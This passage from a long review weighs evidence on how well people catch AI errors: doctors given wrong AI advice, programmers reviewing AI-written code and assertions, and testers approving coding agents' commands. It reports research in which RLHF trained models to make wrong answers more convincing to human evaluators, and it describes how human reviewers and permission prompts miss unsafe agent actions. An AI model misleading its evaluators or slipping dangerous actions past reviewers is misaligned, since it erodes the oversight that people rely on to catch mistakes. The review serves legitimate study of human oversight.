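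So participants do seem to have read too much into finding no contradiction. But the evidence comes from only 12 wrong answers, and misleading information online about a few of them could have had a large influence. Anyone who started out with less confidence in GPT-4 than it deserved also had good reason to become more confident. The research was of some use, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

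Low motivation is unlikely to explain all of this. Participants earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second wave earned another $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Most seem to have been willing to check the answers but unable to do it well, because the subjects were too hard to learn in 20 minutes.

The ten people who worked without AI got about the same share of questions right, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer held anyone back. Still, people who work separately can reveal errors that people who start from the AI's answer miss. If this group's mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, their answers would have disagreed with 73% of its errors but also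 with 27% of its correct answers, and someone would have had to settle those disagreements.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

A more capable AI may also be better at defending a wrong answer. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues review, an AI consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judges, both people and language models, agreed more often with more capable consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the more capable consultants still argued for the wrong answer half the time.

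Ordinary training can have a similar effect without anyone telling the AI to argue for a falsehood. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the model earns the same reward for both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested the effects of this training with 150 hours of human evaluation. After the training, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems.

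In these cases the catch rate falls because the errors have become harder to spot, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not solve the problem. The effect in Wen's experiment depends on what the training rewards, so it may not appear in a model rewarded for passing a reliable automatic test instead of for a person's approval.

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Each copy is more likely to win if it exposes the other's false claims, which the judge might not notice alone. In earlier experiments, judges did better with a debate than with a single consultant who was wrong half the time. A real AI system is a much harder standard to beat, because it usually argues for the answer it rates most likely to be right, and a judge who simply agrees with a good system will do well. Recchia and colleagues knew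 of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who were just given a leading model's explanation of its preferred answer. They tested only simple methods themselves, not a debate with several rounds.

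## Clinical studies of doctors given wrong AI advice

In most clinical experiments on AI oversight, doctors judge a set of cases with an AI's advice, and researchers compare the results with what the same doctors, or a separate group, decided without it. Some of the advice is wrong, either because the researchers planted errors or because a real AI made them. Researchers usually measure harm by how often "negative consultations" occur, in which a doctor gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review in which this happened in 6% to 11% of consultations across several medical specialties.

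The share of consultations in which wrong AI advice leads doctors to abandon a correct judgement depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how doctors respond. Suppose doctors working alone would be right 80% of the time. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and doctors always follow it, they abandon a correct judgement in 4% of consultations. If another AI errs in 30% of cases and doctors follow half of its errors, they do so in 12%. By this measure, the doctors using the first AI look safer, even though they catch none of its errors.

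The count also leaves out cases in which wrong advice reinforces a mistake the doctor has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, calls this "false confirmation".

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In an early experiment of this kind, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

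| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

(The last column combines the two before it.)

The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still misread over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. All three groups, regardless of experience, also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Only the very experienced radiologists did as well as someone who accepted every suggestion.

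Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. The figures may understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one counts as mistaken.

Wrong advice from a colleague may sway doctors as easily as wrong advice from an AI. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which researchers labeled advice as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled doctors under either label. It affected emergency and internal medicine doctors more than it affected radiologists, who have more practice reading X-rays.

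### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, about half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate for genetic testing because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with help from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In both rounds, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

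An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted judgements, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report those 38 as a 7% rate of overturned judgements.

On this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it also brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average:

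| | Average error working alone | Average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 percentage points | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Both results can be true because a small shift near 25% can make a correct answer wrong, while a large improvement elsewhere may not move an estimate across that threshold. Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without the AI, since people who repeat a visual estimate often give a different number. Practice may also explain part of the average improvement, because the AI round always came second.

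Judgements were overturned equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

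There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when rushed. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. This may have been sensible, because their own estimates became less accurate under time pressure while the AI's did not. The AI reduced their average error by 20% with the countdown and 13% without it, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

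### Flawed advice from a language model

Unlike an AI that only estimates a percentage, a language model can generate a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors against such arguments. Their 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician received six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

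About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. Those assigned to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from flawed advice with the benefit of good advice. Suppose doctors would score 75% alone, 85% with good advice and 70% with flawed advice. The gap would be 15 points, of which 5 would be harm from the errors and 10 would be the benefit that the second group never received.

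In a separate experiment, clinicians judged, with and without AI, whether a patient's condition was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that they were right 73% of the time alone and about 76% to 77% with an ordinary AI model, but that a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy. Two thirds of them had not known that an AI could be biased in this way against particular groups of patients, so they were unlikely to look for such errors.

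### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors can also discover that an AI is wrong by seeing whether their patients recover. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested how well this works. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

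The labels were meaningless, because every patient had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, patients had a 70% chance of recovering with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

| Drug and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
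|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The physicians followed the AI's labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, this was an understandable mistake, because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients and so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who compared only those totals would have thought the AI was right. Testing the labels properly meant comparing only the treated patients in each group, but a typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

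The second experiment is stronger evidence that physicians failed to learn. A typical physician left six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those patients recovered. Chance could have made the drug appear to raise the recovery rate by 20 or even 40 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain the 68 points that the average rating implies.

It is less clear how much of this failure was due to the AI, because neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels or physicians who saw labels from a human expert. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public using a patient classification that was not described as an AI's. People often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway, and the labels may simply have led physicians to make that mistake about one group of patients.

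In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. This is weak evidence against the idea that a better reputation makes doctors less careful. But the researchers asked about reliability only after the task, and did not tell anyone that the AI was especially good or bad.

### When experience helps

Experience at least partly protected the radiologists who read mammograms from wrong AI advice. The more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI, by about 0.06 on the reliance scale for each step up through four bands of years worked. The physicians in the labelling experiments had worked for more than ten years on average, but made the same mistake as the public.

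One explanation is that experience helps when doctors can check the evidence in a case themselves. A radiologist can look at the mammogram and see that the suggested category is wrong. Nobody has experience with an invented disease, and the physicians had no medical history or test results to examine. If this explanation is right, experience would help much less when an AI is wrong about something doctors can't see for themselves.

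Doctors' confidence doesn't reliably show how carefully they are checking the AI's advice. Pathologists tended to rely less on the AI for an image when they felt surer of the estimate they had made alone. But they relied on it more when they felt surer while using it, and using the AI raised their average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

The timing of AI advice may matter too. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. The heart-sound trial described earlier found no such benefit from answering first.

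### Weighing the benefit against the harm

Wrong advice can do a lot of damage in a single case while the AI still improves care overall. If correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by g percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by h, an AI that errs in a share e of cases helps on average when

e < g / (g + h)

Suppose correct advice adds 10 points to doctors' accuracy and wrong advice subtracts 40. The AI helps if it errs in fewer than 20% of cases. If it errs in 30%, as the supposed AI did in the main part of the mammogram experiment, accuracy falls by 5 points. If it errs in 5%, accuracy rises by 7.5 points, even though each wrong answer misleads doctors just as much. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make an AI look harmful when a more accurate version would help. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it would understate the harm if wrong advice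 mostly led to missed cancers and correct advice mostly prevented unnecessary tests.

Testing whether better AI weakens oversight requires comparing the catch rate, h, at several levels of AI accuracy. Most of these studies tested wrong advice at only one level. Dratsch and colleagues used a single set of suggestions, Rosbach and colleagues used a single AI, and the labels in both experiments by Vinas and colleagues were equally uninformative. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed with error-free advice, but physicians who received error-free advice had no errors to catch. These experiments show that doctors defer to wrong advice, but not whether they would defer more to a more capable AI.

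### Detection without AI after regular use

When an AI misses something, a doctor can catch the error only by finding what it missed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 20% and cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55%, mainly by detecting very small growths.

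Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens when doctors who regularly use AI work without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

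| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI during a colonoscopy. They also suggest that the randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, if using it made the same doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison.

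Such a decline would also weaken doctors' oversight of the AI. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 adenomas and a doctor would find 70% of the other ten, so together they miss three. If the doctor's detection rate falls by a fifth, to about 55%, they miss between four and five.

But this was an observational study, and the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but acknowledge that other differences could have affected the results. The two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand had the largest declines, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

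Another reason for caution is that examinations with AI found adenomas less often than unassisted examinations had before the AI arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. AI normally increases detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI switched on. The average number of advanced adenomas found without AI hardly changed, so any growths the doctors missed were probably at an earlier stage.

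*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting decline in polyp detection in Norway, where thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That last figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

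The results from the two countries could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their study could also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In addition, the less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years they took part, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

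A drop within three months among doctors with decades of practice looks more like reduced attention than lost ability. If so, it should be easier to reverse. Neither study followed people who learned the job with AI from the start, so neither tested Bainbridge's worry about later generations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

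### Doctors who override or ignore the AI

Doctors also reject good advice. The radiologists overruled about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept an estimate that contradicted their own, whether or not it was right. An article in Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, are the most likely to distrust and override algorithms. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. These findings are consistent with the persistent-resistance hypothesis.

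Some resistance is a reaction to false alarms. The AI used in Norway marks suspicious spots during the examination, and the doctor has to dismiss the false marks. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found the tool's sound signal disturbing and that false marks could be exhausting. They suggest that aversion to the tool may be one reason it didn't help the experienced doctors.

Alerts can be useful even if most of them are wrong. In TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice, two thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right two thirds of the time but would miss every case the device had found.

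Many doctors given an AI stethoscope in a randomised trial stopped using it. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to continue as usual. Over a year, 972 clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. Digital Health reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it only infrequently.

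Practices with the device diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (0.94 times the rate, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). But patients whom doctors examined with the device were 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the comparison practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley cautions in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this second comparison covers only about half of the examined patients and is no longer randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and may have chosen people more likely to have heart disease.

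The researchers attribute the disuse mainly to practical obstacles. The stethoscope added steps to an appointment and did not connect well with patients' electronic records. Doctors who stopped using it for those reasons may not have doubted its results, so their disuse is weak evidence of persistent resistance. The trial shows that an AI can perform well and still have little effect on care if consulting it takes more time than a doctor can spare.

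## Controlled studies of people reviewing AI-written code and commands

A programmer can run an AI's code and see what happens, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether an AI's advice was right. A code reviewer also reads the changed lines, compares them with what the program is supposed to do, and thinks of unusual inputs that might break it. Most teams write automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that passes these tests may still give wrong answers on inputs that nobody thought to include.

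The tests themselves can be wrong too, and AI systems now write many of them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give the example of a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. An AI wrote an assertion (a line of code that raises an error if a condition doesn't hold) requiring that if the function returns true, the list must contain two different numbers that close together. The assertion checks nothing when the function returns false, though it sounds right, so a function that always returned false would pass. It also ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would raise a false alarm if the list were 3, 3 and the function correctly returned true.

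In one experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions. They wrongly rejected 26% of the correct assertions and caught 49% of the wrong ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. At those rates, someone reviewing 1,000 assertions, 100 of them wrong, would catch 49 errors and reject 234 correct assertions. AI-written comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none.

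### An early warning about insecure code

Concern about programmers trusting AI too much predates coding agents. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with 14 who did not. Most participants were students. Those with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of five tasks, but on average rated their code as more secure.

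One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant to add this restriction and accepted code that checked whether the file path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../secrets" passes this check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. The function works on ordinary files, so a simple test would not reveal the problem. Only 12% of participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of those without it.

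The combined effect across the five tasks was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the comparison group had only 14 people. Participants who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less, but they may simply have known more about security. The model used in the experiment also often produced insecure code, so the results are weak evidence of how secure code written with a current model would be.

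### Defects that pass the automatic checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review a coding agent's work. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

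One task was to merge overlapping class times in the same room into a single block. The correct program merges two classes if the second starts before the first ends. The agent's version differed only in using "<=" instead of "<", so it also merged them if the second started exactly when the first ended.

| First class | Second class | Correct result | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | 9:30–10:30 | One block, 9:00–10:30 | One block, 9:00–10:30 |
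| 9:00–10:00 | 11:00–12:00 | Two separate classes | Two separate classes |
| 9:00–10:00 | 10:00–11:00 | Two separate classes | One block, 9:00–11:00 |

The defect appears only with back-to-back classes, so a reviewer who tested two classes that clearly overlap and two that clearly don't would see correct results both times. Just one of the 12 participants who faced this defect fixed it, while nine of 12 fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. The billing task mentioned refunds explicitly, so participants had an obvious test to try. A $50 charge and a $50 refund should leave a balance of zero.

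Over all the tasks with usable results, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They had good reason to be suspicious, since the agent's code was wrong in four of every six tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
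| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted checking.)

Participants rarely skipped checking altogether. More often, they reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own work, without considering what might be wrong. In five cases, participants misread evidence of the defect that was on their screens. Most participants would have appeared diligent in a log that recorded only whether they had run extra tests.

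It is harder to say how much of this was due to inability. Skill probably mattered, since advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Motivation may also have mattered, as one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more.

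Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. In the second round, their average confidence was 4.22 when they fixed the defect and 3.94 when they did not, so a manager could not have used confidence to tell good reviews from bad ones. Their ratings of how thoroughly they checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the task where they succeeded.

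*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed errors in long records of agents' actions, and that a new interface for reading those records made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer reviews may catch more defects, but the five-minute difference also includes time spent on repairs. People also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they fixed the defect (62%, compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Measures of eye movement and heart activity did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

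### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

If people relax because an AI seems reliable, seeing it fail should make them more alert. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure may make people check more carefully again, but that this effect fades after a single success.

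The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. If the effect of a visible failure simply wore off, the fix rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before the failure in a round. It is not obvious why one correct result would push it down to 9%. The difference between 50% and 9% remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but with so few people it could still reflect who happened to receive which order. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

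Feedback on their own mistakes may have helped more. After seeing the results for their three first-round solutions, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking on about 92% of these tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect on 54% of them in the second round, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task they had expected to pass made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Every participant received the feedback, so practice could also explain part of the improvement.

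### One dangerous command among routine requests

Approving an agent's commands is a different job from reviewing finished code, because each decision takes seconds, another request soon follows, and almost all requests are harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest experiment on this kind of oversight. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

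Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results fit the hypothesis that scrutiny fades. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

But the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. A command that would be disastrous on a company's servers may not matter on a test machine, so some testers may have understood the command and approved it anyway. Programmers working on their own projects might refuse more often, though they might also be in more of a hurry.

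The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of that command at random, and people who approve requests quickly may get through more of them. For example, if careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty ones refuse 5%, an early group that is four-fifths careful will refuse 17%. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the rate will then be 5%, even though no one has become less careful.

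Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result. It appeared in a product announcement for an automatic system that replaces most permission prompts, and a low human catch rate made that system look better. The announcement gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether testers couldn't recognise danger or had become reluctant to refuse anything.

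*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people refused both unsafe and safe requests from an agent. Volunteers approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the next action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the safe ones.

Many of these dangers were hard to see. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone. Yet these volunteers caught a much larger share of unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers, who reviewed commands whose dangers were supposedly obvious.

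Differences in how often danger occurred may explain much of the gap, since reviewers have less reason to object when errors are rare. By a rough estimate from signal detection theory, a reviewer who could tell safe requests from unsafe ones as well as Hossain's volunteers, but was more reluctant to object and refused only 13.6% of the unsafe ones, would refuse about 1% of the safe ones. But the two experiments also differed in participants, tasks and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of rarity.

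Habit may also affect which part of a request people read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of software practitioners said they check the file named in a permission request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or its title. Someone who checks only that the file name is familiar could miss a dangerous command that uses the file.

### When reviewers know that an AI wrote the code

The Greek teachers described earlier corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI. Programmers seem to react differently to an AI label. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked students and professionals to choose the better of two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes, and let them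 change their choice.

| Supposed author of the fix they had chosen | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 choices (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| An AI | 30 of 158 choices (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

Students were about three times as likely to abandon a fix when they thought an AI had written it. The code was the same whatever the label, so this is consistent with people continuing to resist AI. But both fixes passed the relevant tests, and the experiment doesn't show whether switching led to a worse choice. Most participants kept their original choice and didn't mention the author when they explained why. The professionals showed no bias against AI, but there were only 14 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias.

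An AI label can also make experienced reviewers take longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but each section was labelled as AI-generated for some participants and not for others.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex 25-line section, but made little difference for very short sections. The average distance their eyes jumped between points did not change, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that people read no more thoroughly. But that distance doesn't measure how well someone is thinking about what they read, and several participants said they checked labelled code more carefully.

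Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time. The label included the instructions supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants used them to understand the code or to check whether it did what the user had asked. Some participants looked mainly for mistakes in logic because they distrusted AI, while others expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

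A trial at Meta found a similar effect in everyday work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an AI system that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed code change. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these changes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta hid the changes unless reviewers chose to open them. Reviewers evidently did not accept the changes they were shown without reading them, though the time they spent doesn't show how many errors they caught.

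### Whether a stronger AI changes the review

None of these experiments compares reviewers of a weaker coding agent with reviewers of a stronger one while keeping the defects the same. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the agent's code was right on a given task, but the agent was equally unreliable for every participant. Khojah and Iannone varied only the supposed author of the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias, fatigue and calibration among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future controlled studies.

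The closest substitute is a study that varied the quality of an AI that helps with the review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small programs and asked 29 developers to find them. In a third of the 72 reviews they analysed, the developer had no existing review to start from. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, and in the rest from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. Developers could keep, change or delete the AI's comments and add their own.

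| Average per review, except the last row | No AI | ChatGPT | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed by the AI | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, problems the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers given ChatGPT's reviews wrote longer reports but identified no more of the planted problems. The reviews already listed 42% of those problems on average. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, which means that, if they kept everything ChatGPT listed, they found only about one in seven of the problems it missed. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. It is still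 evidence of omission errors, in which reviewers overlook problems the AI didn't flag. Developers with an AI review also tended to focus on the lines it flagged, while those working alone commented on a wider range of lines.

One of the problems ChatGPT missed was serious. A program for converting numbers used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal, so one of its main functions gave wrong results. The extra problems ChatGPT reported were mostly less serious. Two experienced developers rated their severity at 1.6 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

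Developers with the perfect AI added an average of 5.6 problems of their own to its list. They saved no significant amount of time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This is evidence against the idea that a better AI immediately makes people careless. But nobody told the developers that the review was complete, and each saw at most one perfect review, so they had little chance to learn to rely on it. The perfect AI also missed none of the planted problems, so the experiment did not test whether developers would catch the occasional serious mistake of a nearly perfect AI.

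## Records of how people supervise coding agents at work

Records from everyday use cover months in which coding agents improved a great deal, so researchers can check whether supervision changed at the same time. The code-review experiments did not compare how people supervise weaker and stronger agents. A typical log contains each approval, refusal and interruption, and how much the agent did between the user's messages, but it seldom shows whether the approved work was wrong.

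Companies can look for indirect signs of quality. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. But code with a silent defect can still pass its tests, and the company acknowledges that it can't tell whether people later used the code or threw it away.

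### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Claude Code's original default was to ask for permission before editing a file or running a command, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
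| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

(A turn is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

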